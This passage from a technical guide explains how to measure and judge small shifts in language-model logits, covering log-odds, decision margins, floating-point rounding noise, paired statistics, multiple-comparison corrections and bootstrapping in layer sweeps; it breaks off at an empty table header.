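The choice of output measure also affects the shape of a curve. Zhang and Nanda reached different conclusions about which token matters when they switched from probability to logit difference on the same runs. A researcher who knows the starting probabilities can convert exactly between the common measures. Judging whether a change is large also requires something to compare it with.

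### How the measures are related

Let z(i) be the logit of token i, and Z the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary, which is the denominator of the softmax. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p(i) = z(i) − log Z

Adding a constant c to every logit also adds c to log Z, so every probability stays the same. A change in a single raw logit therefore doesn't show whether that token became more probable. If an ablation lowers the logit of "Rome" by 0.5 and all other logits by 1, "Rome" becomes more probable. Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit a somewhat unprincipled measure for this reason, but find that it tends to work, especially if researchers first subtract the mean from the logits. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) accounts for common shifts by comparing the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the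 mean logit of all four options.

A change in log-probability is the token's own logit change minus the change in the log of the denominator:

Δlog p(i) = Δz(i) − Δlog Z

For small changes, Δlog Z is roughly the average of the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If "Rome" has a probability of 90%, raising its logit by 0.1 raises log Z by about 0.09, so the log-probability of "Rome" rises by only 0.01 nats.

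In a logit difference, log Z cancels:

Δ[z(Rome) − z(Paris)] = Δlog [p(Rome) / p(Paris)]

The right-hand side is the change in the log-odds of "Rome" against "Paris". A rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105, however the other tokens' logits change.

Log-odds can also compare one token with all the others together, as log [p / (1 − p)]. If a researcher raises one logit by c and keeps the others fixed, that token's log-odds rise by exactly c, because exp(z) for the token grows by a factor of e^c while the sum for the other tokens stays the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, prove this and recommend log-odds because probability and log-probability both have blind spots. The table converts several changes of this kind:

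| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-probability (nats) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | +0.01 | +0.100 | +0.1 |
| 10% | 10.9% | +0.9 | +0.090 | +0.1 |
| 50% | 52.5% | +2.5 | +0.049 | +0.1 |
| 99% | 99.09% | +0.09 | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | +0.17 | +0.998 | +1 |
| 50% | 73.1% | +23.1 | +0.380 | +1 |
| 99% | 99.63% | +0.63 | +0.006 | +1 |
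| 99% | 99.9999% | +1.0 | +0.010 | +9.22 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | −1.0 | −9.21 | −9.22 |

If a token has probability p, a small change Δ in its log-odds changes its probability by about p(1 − p)Δ and its log-probability by about (1 − p)Δ. The probability therefore changes most when p is near 50%. The log-probability changes almost as much as the log-odds when the token is improbable, but hardly changes when p is close to 1.

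The last two rows are based on an example from *Forbidden Facts*. Both changes are about one percentage point in probability and about 9.2 in log-odds, but the log-probability changes by 0.01 nats in one and 9.21 in the other. (The paper prints 0.00001% as the endpoint of the downward case, which is one zero too many.)

These conversions don't apply directly to a logit difference between two chosen answers, because that difference leaves out all other tokens. Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 60%, "Paris" 2% and everything else 38%. Raising the logit of "Rome" by 1 increases its probability to 80.3%. Lowering the logit of "Paris" by 1 increases the logit difference just as much, but raises the probability of "Rome" only to 60.8%.

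### Saturation, rank jumps and other blind spots

Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where it passes the last tokens ranked above it, but shows none of the other changes. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability. The log-probability then levels off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18, which is called saturation. Once the right answer is the top guess, neither has much room to rise, although the logit difference can still grow a lot. Layer 15 might therefore look decisive to someone who saw only the rank, and layer 17 to someone who saw only the probability.

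Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by about 1 percentage point, from 0.2% to 1.5%, or by about 40, from 15% to 57%. A plot of probabilities therefore makes the component that contributes last, when the answer is already close to being the most likely, look most important. In logits, a component that always adds 1 in favour of an answer has the same effect whatever the other components have done. They therefore regard the logit difference as the most natural unit and trust it most when measures disagree.

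The logit difference can still produce false positives. In a denoising experiment, the corrupted prompt usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. Suppose the wrong answer, "Paris", has a logit of 6 and the right answer, "Rome", has a logit of 2. If a patch damages the model so that all logits shrink by half, these become 3 and 1, and the lead of "Paris" falls from 4 to 2. The patch seems to have partly restored the preference for "Rome", although it added no information about the landmark. Checking the log-probability of each answer separately can reveal the error, because this kind of damage generally doesn't make the right answer more probable. However, the log-probability of "Rome" also rises when a component raises the logits of all city names equally, so it can't isolate the choice between "Rome" and "Paris".

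*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) notes that the probability of one answer out of two, p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)], rises whenever their logit difference does, so both measures rank interventions in the same order on a single prompt. Averaged over several prompts, they can rank interventions differently. Suppose the logit difference is 0 on one prompt and 6 on another. One intervention adds 1 on the first prompt only, and a second adds 3 on the second prompt only. The second intervention raises the average logit difference more (1.5 against 0.5), but it raises the average two-answer probability by only 0.1 percentage points, against 11.6 for the first.

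Some tasks have many right answers, such as naming a two-digit year later than a given one. For these, *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the total probability of all wrong answers from that of all right ones. It recommends probability differences for comparing very different prompts, since they always lie between −1 and 1. But probabilities still saturate near 0 and 1, so a change of 0.01 in the difference can correspond to very different changes in logits.

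### Effects as a share of the gap between two runs

A shift of 0.1 logits is easier to judge next to the whole difference that the experiment could have restored. The usual normalised effect is

(LD of the patched run − LD of the corrupted run) / (LD of the clean run − LD of the corrupted run)

where LD is the logit difference. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean result. If the clean and corrupted runs are 10 logits apart, 0.1 logits is 1% of the gap. If they are 0.5 apart, it is 20%.

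When the gap is very small, the ratio becomes large and unstable. Suppose a patch adds 0.1 logits on each of three prompts, whose gaps are 4, 4 and 0.05. The normalised effects are 2.5%, 2.5% and 200%, which average 68%. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 3.7%, which much better describes a patch that has little effect on any of the prompts.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026) faced this problem in *Encoded Early, Used Late* when studying how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the expertise of a conversation partner. They took pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise, added the difference between the internal states at one layer, and used a probe at the last layer to measure how much of it reached that layer. They normalised the effect by dividing it by the gap in the probe's confidence between the two unpatched dialogues, and discarded every cell where this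 gap was below 0.05, which removed 20.1% of the cells. The normalised effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where probes decoded the partner's expertise best, and 0.86 at layer 36.

Their gap is in a probe's probability, not in logits, but the arithmetic is the same. If the patched value is off by 0.02, the normalised effect is off by 0.4 when the gap is 0.05 and by 0.04 when the gap is 0.5. The cut-off limits this error, but some of the remaining cells may have gaps only just above it. The cut-off also restricts the result to cases where the probe can tell the two dialogues apart, so a different cut-off could change the average.

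Other recent work also adjusts for small gaps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) filters out prompt pairs with small denominators, keeping 229 of 256 on one task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) keeps all prompts and divides one average by another, after checking that the average in the denominator stays positive however the prompts are resampled. This gives more weight to prompts with large gaps. Reporting the effect in logits next to the ratio shows whether a large percentage comes from a large effect or a small gap.

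### The margin to the runner-up

Whether a shift in logits changes the model's answer depends on the decision margin, which is the top answer's logit minus the runner-up's. If no logit moves by more than d, the top answer's logit can fall by at most d and any other answer's can rise by at most d, so the answer cannot change if the margin is above 2d (*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, 2026). For example, shifts of up to 0.1 logits cannot change an answer whose margin is above 0.2.

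Yavuz divided each effect by the right answer's margin over the alternative in the ordinary run. A value of 1 means that the margin has fallen to zero, and a value above 1 means that the model now prefers the alternative. For example, a shift of 2 logits reverses a margin of 1.5 but not one of 7. He kept only questions with a margin of at least 1, which also avoided dividing by very small numbers.

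A margin between two fixed answers doesn't show whether the model prefers a third. In one of Yavuz's questions, the right answer was "Germany" and the alternative was "Einstein", but after the patch Qwen3-1.7B began its answer with "Albert". Counting changed answers by margin can therefore give a higher number than counting generated texts that start with the alternative. For Qwen, the counts were 10 of 11 by margin and 9 of 11 by generated text.

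Researchers still often choose the rival token once, on the unmodified model, and keep it. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) explains that if the rival could change during the experiment, the margin would have a kink at each switch, and the first-order approximation used to predict effects would fail there. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) also fixes both tokens, and notes that the result describes only this contrast, not answer accuracy or the quality of generated text. A simple safeguard is to record the top token alongside the margin.

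Margins also predict which answers are fragile. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly. In Qwen, the original margin alone predicted which answers became wrong with an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen answer that became wrong had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct about 87% of the time. A first-order estimate of the shift, based on the change at a middle layer and divided by the margin, reached only 0.683, so dividing by the margin doesn't help if the estimate of the shift is poor.

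*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read images and text. Adding irrelevant text to yes/no questions changed the margin m, which is positive for "yes", to roughly a·m + b. If a is 0.8 and b is −0.4, for example, every "yes" with a margin below 0.5 turns into a "no". In the measured data, answers with larger margins changed less often.

The same average shift in logit difference can change many answers or none, depending on the margins between the logits of the top answer and the runner-up. A shift of 0.2 towards the runner-up on every prompt changes about 10% of a model's answers if 10% of them have margins below 0.2, but none if every margin is above 2.

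### Changed answers

Counting changed answers avoids units, and the count is often what matters in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such all-or-nothing measures suitable for confirming a finished explanation, but not for searching for components. Many components may each contribute a little, and the measure then detects only the one that happens to change the answer.

Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an intervention makes 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 80%, although 8% of the answers changed. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) therefore reports both the share of right answers that became wrong, which is 5% in this example, and the share of wrong answers that became right, which is 20%.

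Steering can change many of a model's answers without making it better at telling cases apart. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) took a model that judges building damage in images and steered it towards fear. This mostly lowered the model's threshold for calling a building unsafe, while its ability to separate unsafe buildings from others fell from 1.52 to 1.03 on a standard scale where 0 is chance. By the usual formulas, the reported values imply that the model flagged about 75% of the unsafe buildings instead of 28%, which would look like a great improvement on its own, but that it also flagged 36% of the others instead of 2%.

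Changes in the order of unlikely tokens can look more important than they are. When Okamoto and Sarti patched later layers, about a third of the five most probable next tokens changed. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, was only around 10⁻⁸, so small that they left it out. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 10⁻⁸ nats means no token's probability changed by more than about 0.007 percentage points. The tokens that entered and left the top five must have been nearly tied or extremely improbable, so this change in rank is weak evidence that the patch affected what the model would write.

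### Small shifts over many tokens

The log-probability a model assigns to a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A shift of 0.01 nats in the same direction on each of 500 tokens adds up to 5 nats, which makes the whole text about 148 times as probable if the shifts are positive. If the shifts have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and a typical total is about 0.2 nats in either direction.

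Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% hardly matters for a one-word answer. But if a model samples 1,000 tokens and gives the intended one a probability of 99% each time, it has about a 0.004% chance of producing the whole text as intended. At 99.9999% per token, the chance is 99.9%.

A tiny shift can also change which token is most probable. If the model always picks the most probable token, it then has a different text to continue, so later choices can change too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two number formats that round differently. In six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 49 to 100% of the outputs differed between formats.

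Rounding differences caused 59 of TinyLlama-1.1B's 100 answers to maths questions to diverge. Where these answers first differed, the median margin between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 logits, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. At matched positions in the answers that stayed the same, the median margin was 5.9 logits. The rounding differences, typically about 0.026 logits, occurred in both groups but changed the answer only where the margin was tiny. On the same kind of question, 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's final answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

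But different text often has the same practical result. On a set of programming tasks, the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct agreed token for token only 26.2% of the time, while their programs both passed or both failed the tests in 97.6% of cases. So anyone who judges a small shift by the resulting text has to decide whether different wording counts as a change.

### Can a fixed threshold define a meaningful shift?

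Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, call a steered response "effective" if the logit difference between two answer options moves at least 0.2 in the intended direction. They acknowledge that researchers have not established how large a shift must be to count as effective, and that the required size probably depends on the task.

Raising one option's logit by 0.2 multiplies its odds by 1.22. In a choice between two options, this raises a probability of 50% to 55%, 99% to 99.2%, and 0.1% to 0.12%. It changes which option is more likely only if the other option's logit was higher by less than 0.2. Of these three changes in probability, only the first is likely to matter for a single answer.

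Their main support for the threshold is that most responses that move in the intended direction also cross it (85.3% with their method, compared with 75.6% for another). This shows that most of the shifts were larger than 0.2, but not that a shift of 0.2 changes behaviour. A stronger vector can also raise the share without giving better control. In their own results, at a steering strength of 8, the logit difference almost always moved, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

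Other experiments show that 0.2 can be too low or too high. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) added a constant to the logits of tokens typical of a desired style in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding 1.0 barely changed which tokens the model chose, because the context had a stronger effect. At 2.0 and above, the constant began to override the context and made the text less fluent. In Du and colleagues' experiments, however, differences of a few hundredths of a logit were enough to change whole answers.

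A relative threshold, set as a fraction of the original difference, adapts to the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses one in a specific case, when a patch puts a component into a state far from its ordinary ones. The library classes the result as harmless if the effect is below 10% of the original difference in scores, and as possibly spurious if it is larger. Relative thresholds help when differences vary widely between prompts, but dividing by a small difference can again make a minor effect look large. For most experiments, it is better to set the threshold from the margins of the task before running the intervention. If the aim is to change at least 5% of a model's answers, the researcher can find the margin below which 5% of them fall and check whether the shift could reach it.

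### Rare outputs

Counting changed answers is the wrong way to measure effects on outputs that a model rarely produces, because these are almost never the top choice. If a harmful output has a probability of one in a million, raising its log-odds by 0.1 increases that probability by about 10%. A test with 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss both the output and the increase. Over a billion queries, the expected number of harmful outputs would rise from 1,000 to about 1,105.

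*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that many queries have a small probability, often below 1%, of producing an unwanted output. At large scale, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so an average shift over all queries can miss changes in those few. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) warns that direct testing is too coarse to estimate the probability of severe but rare behaviours, and develops a way to estimate it for outputs that use excessive computing resources.

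Log-probabilities can reveal differences that sampling cannot. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, which both show up as zero in any sample of ordinary size. The gap between them is 23 nats, far larger than almost any effect in a layer sweep. But over a billion queries, an intervention that lowered an output's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ would prevent only 0.1 outputs on average, while one that raised the log-probability of a one-in-a-million output by 0.1 nats would add about 105.

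## How can a small change be told from noise?

Suppose a researcher ablates layer 15 on 100 prompts about landmarks, and the logit difference between the right city and a wrong one falls by 0.08 on average. The average would have been different with other landmarks, other wordings or another source prompt for the ablation, and the same prompts can give slightly different logits on another computer. If the researcher picked layer 15 because it had the largest effect in a sweep, the measured effect is probably too large. More prompts would shrink some of these errors but not others, so it helps to estimate them separately.

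### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. It can therefore represent only 2⁷ = 128 values from 16 up to 32, spaced 16/128 = 0.125 apart. The steps are half as large between 8 and 16, and twice as large between 32 and 64. Other formats are finer:

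| Format | Binary digits after the leading one | Step between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.125 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.016 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.000002 |

If an intervention raises a logit from 20.00 to 20.08, the bfloat16 values show a rise of 0.125. A rise from 19.95 to 20.03 disappears, because both numbers round to 20. These rounding errors largely cancel in an average over many prompts, but converting the stored logits to a finer format doesn't recover the lost digits.

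Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the gap between 1 and the next number is about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, splits long sums into parts. The order in which it adds them depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (the number of prompts processed together).

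Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and programming problems, using 12 set-ups that varied in chip type, chip count and batch size. They compared the top token's probability at every position up to the point where the outputs first differed. The standard deviation of this probability across the 12 set-ups averaged roughly 0.002 to 0.006 in bfloat16 and 0.0003 to 0.0009 in float16, and was close to zero in float32.

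For a token with a probability of 50%, a standard deviation of 0.004 in probability is about 0.008 nats in log-probability, or 0.016 in log-odds. The error on uncertain tokens is probably larger than these averages, because models are nearly certain of many tokens in such texts, and the probability of those tokens barely changes even when their logits do. Du and colleagues' rounding differences of about 0.026 logits are of the same order of magnitude.

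Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced most of the error to rounding results for storage. Even when a model runs in bfloat16, the GPU does most of the arithmetic within an operation in float32, then rounds the result to 16 bits to store it. Each layer adds rounding errors to those it receives, and the total squared error grew roughly exponentially with depth in the five models they tested. By the final state, the typical error was five to seven times as large in bfloat16 as in float16. This is close to the factor of 8 that would be expected because bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

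They also compared the models' answers to 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions with those from a float32 reference run. The answers differed for 8.0 to 16.5% of questions in bfloat16, 3.8 to 6.0% in float16 and at most 0.01% in float32. The models generated whole responses, so these rates overstate the effect of rounding on a single prediction.

### A noise floor from runs that change nothing

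A researcher can check an experiment's code by running every step of the intervention with a change of zero, for example by adding a vector of zeros or replacing a state with itself. On the same chip and with the same batch, the logits should be identical to the ordinary run's. Any difference points to a mistake, such as the constant offset that may have caused the change of sign in Hahami and colleagues' curve.

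Two runs can give identical results and still contain rounding errors, as long as the errors are the same in both. A researcher can measure the noise floor, the variation that remains when nothing relevant changes, by repeating the run with a different batch size or on another type of chip. The text has to stay fixed, as it did when Zhu and colleagues measured errors layer by layer, because otherwise the model may start generating different text in each run.

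The noise floor probably varies with the depth of the intervention. In a given set-up, the ordinary and altered runs are identical up to the layer where the researcher intervenes, so their rounding errors can differ only after it. An earlier intervention leaves more layers in which the runs can diverge. Researchers could measure the noise at each depth by adding a random vector, far too small to have a meaningful effect, at one layer at a time.

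Suppose rounding makes the logit difference on a single prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs without an intervention. A shift of 0.08 on one prompt is then hard to distinguish from rounding. The average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.005, so a mean shift of 0.08 is much larger than rounding would explain. Rounding is therefore seldom the main problem in a large experiment, unless the researcher measures the ordinary run in one set-up and the altered run in another. The difference between the set-ups may then shift the logit difference in the same direction on many prompts, and averaging doesn't remove that shift.

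Float32 avoids most of this noise. In Zhu and colleagues' tests it made generating text 4.2 to 13.1 times slower, but many sweeps need only one prediction per prompt, so the delay is tolerable. Researchers should check that the whole model uses float32, because Zhu and colleagues found that some attention code in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, switches to a coarser format even when the run is set to float32.

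### Paired changes on 100 prompts

Most of the variation in a typical experiment comes from the prompts. In the invented sweep, the researcher subtracts the logit difference in the ordinary run from the logit difference after the ablation, separately for each of the 100 prompts. At layer 15 these paired changes have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error of the mean, its typical distance from the average over all prompts of this kind, is

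0.40 / √100 = 0.04

The z-score is −0.08 / 0.04 = −2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.158 to −0.002. If layer 15 were the only layer tested, the effect would just pass the usual 5% test, because a layer with an average effect of zero gives a z-score beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

The standard error is this small because both runs use the same prompts. Some landmarks are much easier than others, so the logit difference itself might vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 in each run. Subtracting the two values for the same landmark removes most of that variation:

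variance of the changes = s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

With s₁ = s₂ = 2 and a correlation r of 0.98 between the runs, the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 − 7.84 = 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.40. If the two runs used different landmarks, the correlation would be zero, and the researcher would need 5,000 landmarks in each run to match the standard error of 0.04. A researcher loses the same precision by using the same prompts in both runs but calculating the error bars as if the prompts were different.

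The formula also requires the 100 changes to be independent. If the prompts are 25 landmarks in four wordings each, an unusual landmark counts four times. With m wordings per landmark and a correlation of ρ between changes for the same landmark, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. When ρ is 0.5 and m is 4, the factor is 2.5, so the 100 prompts give only as much precision as 40 independent ones.

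The donor prompt, the source of the replacement values in a resample ablation, can cause a similar problem. If all 100 prompts share one donor, its quirks affect the whole average, and more test prompts don't help. The table assumes that the average effect varies between donors with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Design, mean change −0.08 | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 landmarks, same ones in both runs | 0.040 | −2.0 |
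| 100 landmarks per run, different ones in each | 0.283 | −0.3 |
| 25 landmarks in four wordings | 0.063 | −1.3 |
| 100 landmarks, one donor for all | 0.064 | −1.2 |

Drawing a new donor at random for each test prompt includes the variation between donors in the paired changes, so the ordinary standard error accounts for it. Using 15 donors for every prompt, as McGrath and colleagues did, would reduce the standard error in the last row to about 0.042.

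An experiment with thousands of responses can have few independent prompts. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics and counted the responses in which it broke off and started again. Switching off 26 directions linked to this behaviour lowered the share of these responses from 7.4% of 4,877 to 5.5% of 4,875. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.5 percentage points and z would be about 3.8. But the responses came from only 38 different prompts, so the evidence may be weaker than this z implies. Successful restarts also fell by 30 to 45% on prompts that were not used to choose the directions, which is more reassuring than a high z on the original prompts.

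### One lucky layer among 32

In a sweep, a researcher tests every layer and usually notices the most extreme one. If none of the 32 layers has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes the 5% test is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

If none of the 32 layers has a real effect, an average of 1.6 will still pass a test at the 5% significance level. With a standard error of 0.04 logits, the lowest of the 32 means would typically be around −0.083 logits, so a lowest mean of −0.08 would be ordinary.

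The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, leaving 0.16% for each of the 32 layers. A layer then needs a |z| above about 3.16, which for a standard error of 0.04 means an average change of at least 0.126 logits. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but it makes a small real effect hard to detect. If layer 15 truly has an average effect of −0.08, the chance of detecting it, which statisticians call power, is as follows:

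| Prompts | Standard error | Power, layer 15 tested alone | Power, Bonferroni for 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 52% | 12% |
| 200 | 0.028 | 81% | 37% |
| 400 | 0.020 | 98% | 80% |

About 400 prompts are therefore enough for the conventional 80% power, since (3.16 + 0.84)² × (0.40/0.08)² = 400, where 0.84 is the z-value for 80%. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many prompts. If the sweep is only meant to find candidates for further tests, a researcher can instead limit the expected share of false positives among the selected layers and miss fewer real effects.

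### Bootstrapping over prompts

Unlike the standard formula and Bonferroni, bootstrapping takes account of how the layers' errors are related, provided that the researcher resamples whole prompts. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and about 37 don't appear at all. The researcher then recalculates the curve for all 32 layers. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each layer gives a confidence interval. If the prompts include several wordings for each landmark, the researcher should draw landmarks instead of individual prompts and keep each landmark's wordings together.

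The errors at neighbouring layers tend to be similar because all layers are tested on the same prompts. When an experiment patches the whole stream, the patched states at neighbouring layers also differ by only one layer's output. Noise can therefore produce a broad, smooth hump, so a smooth curve isn't good evidence that its peak is real. The Bonferroni threshold remains valid when layers are related, but it is stricter than necessary. If all 32 layers always moved together, they would amount to a single test, and the threshold would be 1.96 again.

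A researcher can find a suitable threshold between these extremes by randomly reversing signs. For each prompt, the researcher tosses a coin and, on tails, reverses the sign of all 32 of that prompt's changes, which keeps the relationships between layers intact. The researcher then recalculates z for each layer, records the largest |z|, and repeats the process many times. The threshold is the value that 5% of these largest |z| values exceed. The method assumes that rises and falls of the same size are equally likely when a layer has no effect.

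The same resamples can test whether the jumps in a layer-by-layer curve are more than noise. Suppose layer 15 has an effect of −0.08 and layer 16 has one of −0.05, both with a standard error of 0.04. Only the first is significant at the 5% level, but this isn't evidence that the layers differ. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference of −0.03 also has a standard error of 0.04, so its z is only −0.75. The researcher can also count how often each layer has the most negative effect. If layer 15 does in 40% of the resamples and layer 16 does in 30%, the data don't show which of the two matters more.

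Bootstrapping estimates only the variation that comes from sampling prompts of the same kind. It can't show how results for landmarks would compare with results for capital cities, or correct a biased measure such as the whitespace score in Li and colleagues' maths experiment.

### Confirming a chosen layer on new prompts

The effect measured at a chosen layer is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to shrink when someone measures it again. A researcher can get a fair estimate by choosing the layer with one set of prompts and measuring its effect with another. The second step tests only one layer, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. About 200 new prompts give 80% power to detect an effect of −0.08.

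But the first step can still pick the wrong layer. If only layer 15 of 32 has a real effect, a researcher who selects the layer with the lowest value on 100 prompts will pick layer 15 only about half of the time. If the confirmation then fails, the selected layer's result was probably due to chance, but another layer may still have an effect.

The new prompts should contain new landmarks, since reworded versions of the old ones would keep many of the chance features that affected the first result. The researcher also has to fix the strength of the intervention, the token position and the output measure beforehand. Trying three steering strengths and two measures on 32 layers gives 192 results to choose from, even if the final plot shows only 32.

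### Claims that a layer has no effect

An experiment may be too small to detect a layer's effect, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, a researcher can use an equivalence test, which requires deciding beforehand how large an effect must be to matter for the task. If the threshold is 0.1 logits in either direction, one test has to rule out an average effect of −0.1 or lower, and another has to rule out +0.1 or higher. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the average effect lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1.

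| Mean change | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.146 to −0.014 | Probably below zero, may exceed the limit |
| −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.116 to +0.016 | Undecided |
| −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.086 to +0.046 | Too small to matter |
| −0.03 | 0.004 | −0.037 to −0.023 | Real, but too small to matter |

Smaller limits require many more prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.40 and the true effect is zero, the test has 80% power with about 140 prompts for a limit of 0.1, but needs about 550 for a limit of 0.05.

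An equivalence test on the average can't rule out effects on individual prompts. If the paired changes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.40, while runs that change nothing vary by only 0.05, the ablation is changing predictions in both directions and the changes cancel out in the average. Plotting the changes prompt by prompt, or splitting them by type of landmark, may show where the layer helps or hurts.

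### How strong is the evidence from a sweep of 36 layers?

*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* reports that amplifying a layer's most active neurons improved accuracy for 21 of the 36 layers in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by up to 1.17 percentage points. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. The researchers used 70% of the questions in each subject to find the most active neurons, then multiplied the activations of the top 100 in a layer by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2. They compared the layers on another 10% and kept the last 20% for a final test.

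MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the comparison of layers used about 1,200 and the final test about 2,400. The published percentages fit this estimate. For example, the unedited model's score of 12.78% in chemistry corresponds to 29 of 227 questions.

Layer 18, the best layer, gained about 14 questions. How surprising that is depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If D answers changed and the layer had no real effect, the standard error of the net gain would be about √D questions. With 60 changed answers (5%), the standard error is 7.7 and z is 1.8. If 36 independent layers all had no effect, the best would then typically gain about 16 questions, more than layer 18 did. Layer 18's gain would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 36 layers, a z of about 3.2, only if fewer than 20 answers changed.

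That 21 of 36 layers helped is weak evidence too. If each layer were equally likely to help or hurt, there would be about a 20% chance that 21 or more helped. Since all the layers were tested on the same questions, their results are probably related, which makes lopsided counts even more common.

The final test is better evidence because its questions were not used in the selection. Amplifying neurons in all 21 selected layers at once raised accuracy from 31.56% to 32.92%, a gain of about 33 questions. This gain is significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 280 answers (12%) changed between right and wrong. An intervention in 21 layers could well change more than that, so the improvement remains uncertain.

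Amplifying neurons in all 36 layers lowered accuracy to 29.41%, about 85 questions below the result for the 21 selected layers. That gap is too large to be noise under any plausible number of changed answers. The selection may have found useful layers, or intervening in more layers may simply do more harm. Testing 21 randomly chosen layers would help distinguish these explanations.

Results for single subjects are less reliable because the groups are small. Philosophy had the largest drop, 4.95 points, but that is a net loss of only five correct answers out of 101. Even if five answers got worse and none improved, five changes that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way about 6% of the time, like five coin tosses that come out all heads or all tails. The study interprets such differences as a sign that a fixed intervention suits some subjects better than others.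 That may be true, but the drop in philosophy is weak evidence for it.

The study's main method, which adapts the intervention to each question, doesn't depend on this sweep. It raised the same model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 31.43% to 38.37%, about 170 more correct answers, which is far more than the choice of test questions could explain. The unedited model scores 31.43% here and 31.56% in the earlier comparison, a gap of about three questions. Rounding or a small difference in the set-up could produce that gap.

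### Circuits change with the sample of prompts

When researchers select dozens of components at once, small errors can change the whole result. Méloux and colleagues examined this for circuits on three tasks: choosing the right name in sentences about who gave what to whom, matching a verb to its subject, and naming a year later than a given one. When they measured the effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used a common approximation, which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

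An average can be precise even when the effect varies widely across prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, z is still 5. In the invented sweep, the standard deviation is five times the mean. Circuits probably change so much because the search has to include or exclude each connection, so when many connections have scores close to the cut-off, small errors determine which ones are included.

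To measure the consequences, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the entire search on each, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The last column gives the number of shared connections if each circuit had 100:

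| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Shared connections out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
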